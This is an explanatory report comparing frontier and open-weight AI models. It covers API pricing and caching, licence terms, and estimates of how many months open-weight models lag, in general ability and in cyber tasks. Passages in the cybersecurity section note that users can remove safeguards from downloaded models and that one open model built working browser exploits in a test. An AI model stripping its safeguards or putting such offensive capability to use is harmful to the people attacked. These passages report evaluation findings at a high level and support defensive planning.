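# Frontier models and cheaper open-weight models: the capability gap, mixed use and pricing power

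## Open-weight models, premium models and the question of who pays for what

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, subject to a licence. Customers can use a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through the developer's own products or resellers the developer has chosen. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Open-weight models match the best closed models some months later and usually cost much less to use, and some companies now divide their work between the two. The main frontier providers, which sell models at or near the highest capability publicly available, are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They have charged premium prices for their lead. Whether they can continue depends on how fast open-weight models follow and how much work needs the best model.

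### What a download changes

A large language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs text through the model and adjusts its billions or trillions of weights until it can predict text and then write it. Much of what the model has learned lies in the weights, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Developers also release open-weight models small enough for a phone.

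An open-weight model can have many sellers, while a closed model is sold only by its developer and any resellers the developer accepts on its own terms. Hosting providers, which run open-weight models and sell access to them, pay for chips, power and staff but don't have to recover the cost of training, which the developer has already paid. Hosts of the same model compete mainly on price and speed. In July 2026, The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, charged $0.28 per million tokens (short pieces of text, the unit in which providers bill) for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18.

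Prices are low partly because hosts compete and partly because many open-weight developers have designed their models to be cheap to run. These models use an architecture called mixture of experts, in which only a fraction of the model processes each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters and activated 32 billion of them at a time, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues report in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

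A developer cannot take back an open-weight model that customers have already downloaded. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable worldwide for three weeks, after the US government tried to withhold it from everyone except American citizens. The Economist reported that the episode led many companies to examine their dependence on single laboratories and to try open-weight alternatives.

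Licences can greatly narrow this freedom. Under Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, a company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Companies that use the model only internally are exempt. The blog Interconnected called the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. The open competition that drove down the price of V4 Flash may therefore not develop for K3. When Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Doubleword, a hosting provider, charges the same for immediate answers and half as much for work it may finish overnight. The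 licence is a plausible reason that prices are so similar, because a developer that must approve each large host can ask for a share of the revenue. The cost of serving so large a model could also be keeping prices high.

"Open-weight" does not mean "open source". An open-source program comes with everything an outsider needs to study and rebuild it. For an AI model, that would include much of the training code and data, although researchers dispute how much, and few developers release that much. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious with models whose origins they cannot fully examine. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) uses a looser test and counts a model as fully open if the Open Source Initiative has approved its licence, as it has Apache and MIT. Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 pass, and their weights, architecture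 and code are public. Kimi K3 does not pass, and Moonshot describes it only as open-weight, which Willison credits.

### Tokens, cached input and subscriptions

An English token is roughly three to four characters, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*. Providers set separate prices per million tokens for input (everything the customer sends, including documents and instructions) and output (what the model writes). They charge a lower rate for cached input, which is text the model has already processed in earlier turns. OpenAI says it calculates the charge by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results.

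Anthropic gives a worked case in its *Pricing* page. An hour of coding with Claude Opus 5.5, the company's second most expensive current model, takes 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. At $4 and $20 per million the tokens cost $0.50. If 40,000 of the input tokens are cached, they cost about $0.35. (Anthropic adds $0.08 for an hour on its managed service.)

Caching matters far more in long sessions. In a harness (software that gives a model tools, files and instructions, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex), the model re-reads the session's history at every step of a task. If the history stays at about 100,000 tokens and the model takes 50 more steps, it re-reads five million tokens. That would cost $20 at Opus 5.5's full input price, but it costs $1 at the cached price. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model, the cost falls from $40 to the same $1, because Anthropic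 charges $0.20 per million cached tokens on both. A buyer who compares only the headline prices will therefore overestimate how much the better model adds to the cost of long work.

The table shows December 2026 list prices from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The price for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the one Willison recorded at its October launch in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The last column shows what Anthropic's example session would cost at each price, without caching and assuming every model uses the same number of tokens.

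| Model | Type | Input, per million | Output, per million | Example session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | closed, top model | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | closed, top model | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | closed, one step down | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | closed, cheaper model | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.25 |
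| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | closed, cheapest Claude | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | open-weight | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.25 |

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Franzen, in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026), expected the model to become the strongest open-weight model in the world on release. It costs a quarter of what Fable 5.2 and Astra cost, even after Anthropic cut its top price from $10 and $50. But it costs the same as OpenAI's cheaper model and twenty times as much as Haiku 5.5 (four times as much once a Haiku prompt passes 100,000 tokens and Anthropic's higher rate applies). An open-weight model is therefore not always the cheapest, and the inexpensive choice for a given task may well come from a frontier provider.

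Open-weight models also vary widely in cost. In July the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculated the average cost per task of running models on its test suite. Fable 5 cost $2.75 and Kimi K3 $0.95, while The Decoder reports $0.32 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Not everyone pays list prices. For batches of requests that can be answered later, Anthropic charges half its standard rate and Moonshot charges 60%. Many people pay by subscription instead of by token. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The vendor Yotta Labs (2026) wrote in October that OpenAI offered the previous version of Astra in ChatGPT's higher plans with a weekly or monthly cap on messages. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* lists monthly plans at $19, $39, $99 and $199. Until subscribers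 reach their cap, another request to the premium model costs them nothing extra, so they save no money by sending easy work elsewhere.

### The sellers, and why some of them give weights away

Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI sells the GPT models and ChatGPT, and Google sells the Gemini models. The four most important open-weight developers are Chinese. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its R1 model of January 2025 triggered a fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's market value that was the largest one-day loss any US company had suffered. Moonshot is a start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, is China's leading cloud provider. More than a dozen other Chinese organisations also release models. Fortune (2026) reports that one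 of them, the internet company Meituan, trained a model of 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips.

American companies helped start this practice. Meta popularised open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, OpenAI and Google now offer open-weight models alongside their closed flagships, and the start-up Thinking Machines released its first, Inkling, in July 2026. By the end of 2025, American open models had fallen behind Chinese ones. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best American open model, on a leaderboard where users vote on answers, though they add that developers can game such rankings.

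Hosting providers and intermediaries connect developers with customers. Most developers post their model files on Hugging Face, and OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosting providers. No one has a full count of open-weight use because companies that run models on their own machines don't report it.

A shortage of computing capacity can give a company a reason to publish a model it spent heavily to train, as Moonshot's launch of K3 shows. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. US export controls have limited Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a developer use computing capacity that other companies have already built. Moonshot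 still sells its own access and subscriptions, and its licence leads the larger hosts to negotiate with it.

Alibaba uses its open-weight Qwen models to draw customers to its cloud. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own and appear to work with clients on other companies' infrastructure. DeepSeek has also reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. Open releases also bring researchers at these laboratories the standing they want in their field. Rivals then feel pressure to follow. Baidu, whose chief executive had long argued for closed models, began publishing weights in June 2025. The Chinese state encourages open releases, mostly by creating favourable conditions, and DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous. Meinhardt and colleagues judged in December 2025 that nobody yet knew how lucrative these strategies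 would be.

### The argument against premium prices

When Moonshot launched K3, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) raised the question of how long American labs could charge top prices for frontier-level models. The Economist set out much of the argument the same month. The full argument has four premises.

Open-weight models appear to reach any given level of capability within months of frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The main objection is that public tests may make open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private.

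The second premise is that much of the work people give to AI needs no more than that level. A Mozilla report cited by The Economist found that users now widely regard open-weight models as good enough for many tasks, though still behind in reasoning and complex agentic work. Anthropic's own advice to customers is consistent with this, since it recommends Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for most everyday coding and office work. The newsletter Interconnects objects that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so the standard for "good enough" keeps rising.

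Users must also be able to split their work between models with little effort or expense. Switching is technically easy because Moonshot and hosts such as Doubleword accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can often switch by changing a web address, a key and a model name. According to Fortune, the delivery company DoorDash already sends what its chief technology officer calls "lower-level work" to Kimi and reports better quality at lower cost, though he gave no figures. However, someone has to check the cheap model's answers and redo the bad ones, and moving a session to a new model halfway through means paying the full input price for its whole history again.

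The fourth claim, based on these three premises, is that frontier providers keep only the hardest work and cannot charge much for the rest. The objection is that the hardest work may bring in most of the money, and that frontier providers with cheap models of their own can compete for everything else.

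## What "months behind" means, and how large the gap is

The argument against premium prices for frontier models rests on how far open-weight models lag behind them. Researchers in 2026 estimated that lag at about two to ten months. Much of the variation comes from differences in how they measured it, so each estimate makes sense only alongside its method.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Most researchers measure the capability gap with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking them. They pick a score and count the time between the day a closed model first reaches it and the day an open-weight model first does. A single pair of models can mislead, so they usually repeat this for many scores and average the results.

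OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model that reasons at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. It passed several scores that no closed model had reached before. DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same scores when it came out on 20 January 2025. For each of those scores, the gap was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 can be read as two different gaps. The backward-looking gap is how far the best open-weight model trails at a given time. In January 2025, it matched the best closed model from 4.3 months earlier. The forward-looking gap is how long it will take for an open-weight model to match a particular closed model. For o1-preview, released in September 2024, nobody could know this until R1 came out. Figures such as "four months behind" are nearly always backward-looking, because until an open-weight model catches up, the time elapsed gives only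 a minimum for the forward-looking gap. To use such a figure to forecast when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model, a buyer has to assume that the delay will stay the same.

The size of the lag also depends on the date at which the count stops. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model to the day the developer published the weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model at that level. But Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, as Willison recorded, so customers who didn't need the weights waited only 52 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had overtaken K3.1 Pro. All three numbers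 are correct. The lag at release measures how fast Moonshot caught up, and the lag on a given day measures how old the best freely available capability is.

Some sources instead report the gap in points, the difference between two models' scores on the same index on the same day. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index Raschka used and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31 points. Either measure can change without the other. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, K3.1 Pro fell further behind in points, but its lag in months did not change because Fable 5.1 was still the first closed model to have reached 337. If the closed developers released nothing for half a year, the lag would grow by six months while the gap in points stayed the same.

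### General capability

Epoch AI has measured the gap twice on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it compared the best open-weight and closed models since January 2023 and found an average delay of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), which it rounded to three in its headline. The gap varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model from mid-2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini.

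Epoch AI calculated the four-month figure for January to May 2026 differently. For every day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch AI treated it as having caught up. This is a generous rule. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average delay rose from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. For instance, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4.

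Epoch noted that four months is slightly more than the three it had found before, but this is weak evidence that open-weight models lost ground. Four months lies well inside the interval around the earlier estimate, and the two calculations used different methods. The October one compared the two groups at each level of the index, while the May one averaged over days.

The comparison across 17 benchmarks applied the threshold method most literally. It set a threshold at roughly every five percentage points on each benchmark and measured how long open-weight models took to reach each one, which gave about 110 delays. Nine of the benchmarks were public and eight private. The delay was almost twice as long on the private ones, but in both groups the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Because the two groups share no benchmarks, this pattern is less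 likely to be an accident of a few tests.

Raschka used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis built to compare models from different years. According to *开放权重模型比较*, Artificial Analysis' page ranking open-weight models, the index relies on item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing that estimates ability from the questions a candidate got right and how hard they were. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. On 3 December, the best Chinese model was about three months behind and the best American one was 177 days, or about six months, behind.

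R1's 130 days match the worked example exactly, which is reassuring, since Raschka's index and the 17 benchmarks overlap only in part.

Other estimates fall in the same range. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used the evaluator METR's data on time horizons, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, but its figure is close to Epoch's. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, found a delay of 3.4 months on the main index of Artificial Analysis for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated the same model similar overall to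 GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That implies a delay of about six months.

### Cybersecurity

Governments have measured the gap in hacking ability with particular care, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models on cyber tasks since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gave its first public estimate of the gap. On 70 short tasks, each testing one skill such as finding a vulnerability or breaking an encryption scheme, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

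AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. On one network, the attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model of similar age. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall from poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. Its overall estimate of the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open-weight models of January to September 2025.

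That estimate came with a warning that nobody yet knew whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps in cyber ability made in April 2026 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were among the largest AISI had seen. By December one open-weight model had done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new and better defended networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. K3.1 Pro launched in October and its weights were released in November, a delay of four to five months, and AISI concluded that the gap "has broadly held".

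Epoch built a separate index for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index in October 2026, with a score that closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch's measurement is at the low end of his range, and AISI's is mostly below it.

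The size of the lag does not show how much a lagging model can still do. In another Epoch test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had written but not yet delivered to users (summarised in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general index, 2023 to 2025 | 3 |
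| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general index, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | public tests; private tests | 4–6; 8–10 |
| CAISI | 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall; cyber | 6; 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | cyber | 4–7 |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | cyber | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general index, best model; best US model | 3; 6 |

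The tests do not yet support a firm ranking of fields by how far behind open-weight models are. Epoch's two figures for 2026 suggest that the gap is larger in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, while its overall ability matched a model six months older. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

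### Why the estimates differ

Some developers train towards public tests, either by failing to remove the questions from their training data or by building practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark. Epoch thinks it plausible that open-weight developers pursue public scores more aggressively than closed ones, so it expects its own figure to understate the gap. The 17-benchmark comparison speculates that the delay is even longer in real work than on private tests, because the large closed developers have more paying business customers and learn from their use.

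Private tests may instead overstate the gap. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The organisation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles has to send them through the closed developers' own services to test their models. If this exposure helped closed models reach some scores earlier, the measured gap is too long. The true gap could be longer or shorter than the private estimate.

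Hosting can also make tests underestimate open-weight models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting providers instead of the developer's own service, and those providers' versions sometimes perform slightly worse. AISI did not use the developers' own services either. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and it says its results probably underestimate them a little.

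The choice of thresholds also affects the measured gap. When a new open-weight model passes several thresholds at once, the 17-benchmark average counts the delay for each one, including those that closed models passed long ago. Kimi K2.5 added a ten-month delay on one ARC-AGI threshold this way, although it also reached thresholds that closed models had passed much more recently. Raschka looked only for the first closed model to equal the new one, so the older thresholds did not enter his figures. This would make the 17-benchmark average longer than his even if both had used the same tests.

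Benchmarks rarely include every model. If a test leaves out the first open-weight model that would have passed a score, the measured delay lasts until a later one passes it. The 17-benchmark researchers discarded delays where they thought a missing model would have changed the answer. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make most of these judgements and overruled it in a few cases, always to keep a delay it would have dropped. Epoch had a similar difficulty in October 2025, when it had too few results to score OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and warned that the latest gap probably looked larger than it was. The effect of luck is harder to remove. The first model to pass a score has often been a little lucky, and since most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, closed models have more chances of an early lucky pass.

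All these estimates measure from the date a closed model goes on sale, but its developer may have had the capability for months by then. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also consider the case that Anthropic finished training the model behind Claude Fable 5 in mid-February 2026, 114 days before release. If so, Anthropic had had the capability for more than nine months when Ergo matched it in December. Open-weight developers also delay releasing finished models, so the gap between training dates would be smaller. The longer gap, measured from the end of the closed model's training, matters for security planning but has little bearing on prices, because customers cannot buy an unreleased model.

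Frontier models also improve more in a month than they used to. On Epoch's index, OpenAI moved from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158 with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a gain of 8 points in more than eight months. Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September 2026, scored 166, the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported 174 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic had gained another 8 points in about ten weeks, more than Epoch had expected from the earlier trend. An open-weight model that is three months behind in December 2026 may therefore have a larger capability gap than one that was four months behind in May. The comparison is rough, because Epoch re-estimates its scores as results come in, and a few releases can't establish a new trend.

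### Kimi K3, near the top on tests and lower in daily use

Kimi K3 shows how much these measurements can differ for a single model. When Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, it outperformed every earlier open-weight model. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. Only Claude Fable 5 (60) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59) scored higher, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts told the South China Morning Post the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

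Moonshot's own results for K3 were more mixed than the headlines. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published scores, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's second-best model at the time, on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5, Anthropic's best, on only 12. K3 therefore trailed Fable 5 even on benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, which probably favor K3.

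SemiAnalysis got a better result for K3 than Moonshot did. Its analysts tested models on four recent benchmarks of long, independent work in coding, command-line tasks, web research and bank customer service. They preferred newer tests, which models are less likely to have memorised, and ran most of them themselves. K3 scored higher than Fable 5. By the threshold method, the gap on these tasks had closed about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.

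Yet Cloutier and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for their daily work. They say this is because Anthropic has built better products around its model, including the Claude Code harness, and because benchmarks are an imperfect measure of real work, especially public ones that developers can train towards.

The preference of one firm's staff is limited evidence. They knew which model they were using, and they had long used Claude's tools when K3 arrived. Their first reason is also about the harness, and a customer could in principle run K3 in a better one than Moonshot's. The second reason is more serious. If K3's developers tuned it to tasks like those in the tests, it could beat Fable 5 on four benchmarks and still make more mistakes on other kinds of work.

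Raschka's calculation is less favorable to K3 than the SemiAnalysis tests. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released at the end of July, which dates its capability to late April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. K3 was therefore roughly equal to the best closed model of the spring and weaker than Fable 5, which came out in June. This fits both Moonshot's own benchmark count and the Intelligence Index, where K3 trailed Fable 5 by three points. It is also compatible with the staff's preference for Fable. The SemiAnalysis result is the outlier, and it covers coding and agentic tasks, on which open-weight developers have improved fastest.

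### Matching the estimate to the question

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objects to any single figure for the gap. He argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (April 2026) that treating the gap as one "distance" hides which capabilities the open-weight models have covered. Each estimate is more useful when applied to the question it was designed for.

A company that was satisfied with an earlier closed model and wants to know whether it can now switch to an open-weight one needs today's backward-looking gap. By Raschka's measure, a buyer who found Claude Fable 5.1 good enough in September 2026 could expect similar general ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. If the buyer's work is very different from the public benchmarks, the gap of eight to ten months found on private tests is a safer guide, and the equivalent closed model is one from early 2026.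 A trial on the company's own tasks is better than either estimate.

A company that will not use Chinese models has to turn to Ergo, which is about six months behind. The delay is longer still for people who want to run a model on their own ordinary computer. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

On releasing a new top model, Anthropic or OpenAI would instead want to know how long customers will have no open-weight equal. Past delays are the only guide to this forward-looking gap. In Raschka's list, the major open-weight releases were between 64 and 175 days behind when their weights appeared. Fable 5.2 came out in November, and no open-weight model has matched it yet. The shortest delays also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they were, because K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 only after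 Anthropic had released the stronger Opus 5.5.

For network defenders, the relevant gap is the time between a closed model's release and the publication of open weights with similar cyber ability. AISI describes this as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. The range to plan with is four to seven months, and prudent defenders would use the lower end.

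The gap in index points is useful to someone choosing today between the best closed model and the best open-weight one, because it measures the current difference in quality. But a point doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in practice. A three-point gap may be unnoticeable when drafting emails but decisive in a long coding task, where small errors accumulate.

### Whether the gap is closing

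Cloutier and colleagues make the clearest case that the gap is shrinking. They argue that a single trend line misleads, because models reach the top scores on each generation of benchmarks and testers then replace it. So they split the history of language models into three eras and timed how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the first era, Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about seventeen months after its March 2023 release. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, after 8.5 months. The era of agents began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months. The catch-up time roughly halved from each era to the next.

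Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the last one depends on the choice of closed model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it, less than a third below the second era's 8.5 months. The second data point is just as sensitive to the choice of benchmark. The original R1 caught up with o1-preview in 4.3 months on thresholds in other benchmarks, and if that figure replaces the 8.5, the catch-up time did not fall between the second era and the third.

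The method also measures the time taken to reproduce an advance, which is different from the distance to the frontier. By the time the updated R1 had matched o1-preview, OpenAI and Google had already released o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. SemiAnalysis's data show the gap in points moving in cycles. A closed developer pulls ahead with an advance, the others work out how it was done, and the gap shrinks until the next advance. On SemiAnalysis's scale, the best open-weight model was 35.8 points behind at the start of the first era and 12.1 points behind at the start of the reasoning era.

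The gap on the Intelligence Index also widened and narrowed during 2026. At the end of April the best open-weight models were 6 points behind GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). K3 cut the gap to 3 points in July. In September and October, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new flagships while Chinese developers released mostly small, fast models, and the gap reached 12 points. K3.1 Pro cut it to 3 again in October, according to the Chinese columnist 佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026). By 4 December it was back to 11 or 12, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

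Part of the rise from 3 to 12 may be an artefact. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index between versions, and harder tests reveal differences between models that easier ones miss. K3 scored 57 in July and its stronger successor scored 55 in October, so the two scores cannot be on the same scale. But the gap has certainly reopened since October, because Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November and no open-weight developer has released a comparable one yet. The two companies now release models every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era, so the gap can reopen faster.

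The gap has been steadier when measured in months. Since the spring of 2026, most estimates of the general gap on public tests have fallen between three and six months, and AISI's cyber estimate held steady from July to December. The gap is much shorter than in 2023, when open-weight models were a year or more behind GPT-4. Whether it has narrowed since early 2025 depends on the measure. AISI found a shorter delay in cyber than a year before, and yaroslavvb's figures fell from a peak of 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, to between 2 and 3.5. But the 17-benchmark comparison found that the gap has grown since January 2025. These last two results differ partly because yaroslavvb's series starts from its high point, V3, while the 17-benchmark series starts from its low point, R1, which came out only a month later.

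Doubleword, which has a commercial interest in open-weight models, ran into the same problem when it tried to forecast when they would catch up. One measure in its *Prediction* pointed to parity on 3 December 2026, while another gave a lag of just under five months that had hardly changed over the whole period. Much of the apparent progress came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most other tests, the gap had widened somewhat. On 3 December, the predicted date of parity, Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

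## Why open models catch up, and what could stop them

Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the frontier on far smaller budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute, the processing power that trains and runs models, as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (which trades as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI spent even more. More compute lets a company run more experiments, train bigger models and serve more customers. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models, expressed surprise in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given the difference in compute.

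Followers can save compute by copying ideas, using methods that have improved since the leader trained its model, and training on the leader's outputs. These savings reduce followers' compute disadvantage only if they help followers more than leaders. If a new method halves the compute everyone needs, a leader with ten times as much compute as a follower keeps that tenfold advantage.

### Copying ideas and skipping the search

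Frontier companies use most of their compute for experiments, many of which lead nowhere. A follower that knows which approach worked can skip much of this search. Even the news that something is possible helps, because rivals then commit people and compute to it. After OpenAI announced o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. In biology, a small academic team that knew only the broad design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, built a rival within seven months. The rival scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against AlphaFold's 90%.

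Chinese developers also publish many of their methods. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) sees this deliberate sharing as an advantage over Silicon Valley, where engineers pass on technical secrets privately to friends. He visited laboratories in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai in April 2026. Huxiu's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026), an interview about the trip, describes researchers in their early twenties who work on core projects, have close ties to universities and adopt new methods quickly.

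But frontier companies also gain ideas and people. They read the same papers and can study the open-weight models themselves. Epoch AI puts early-career research salaries at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a twofold difference after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

Copying also takes time. A developer that understood a new closed model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. In practice, followers also have to work out many details for themselves. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they are still doing their own research. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

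### Less compute for the same result

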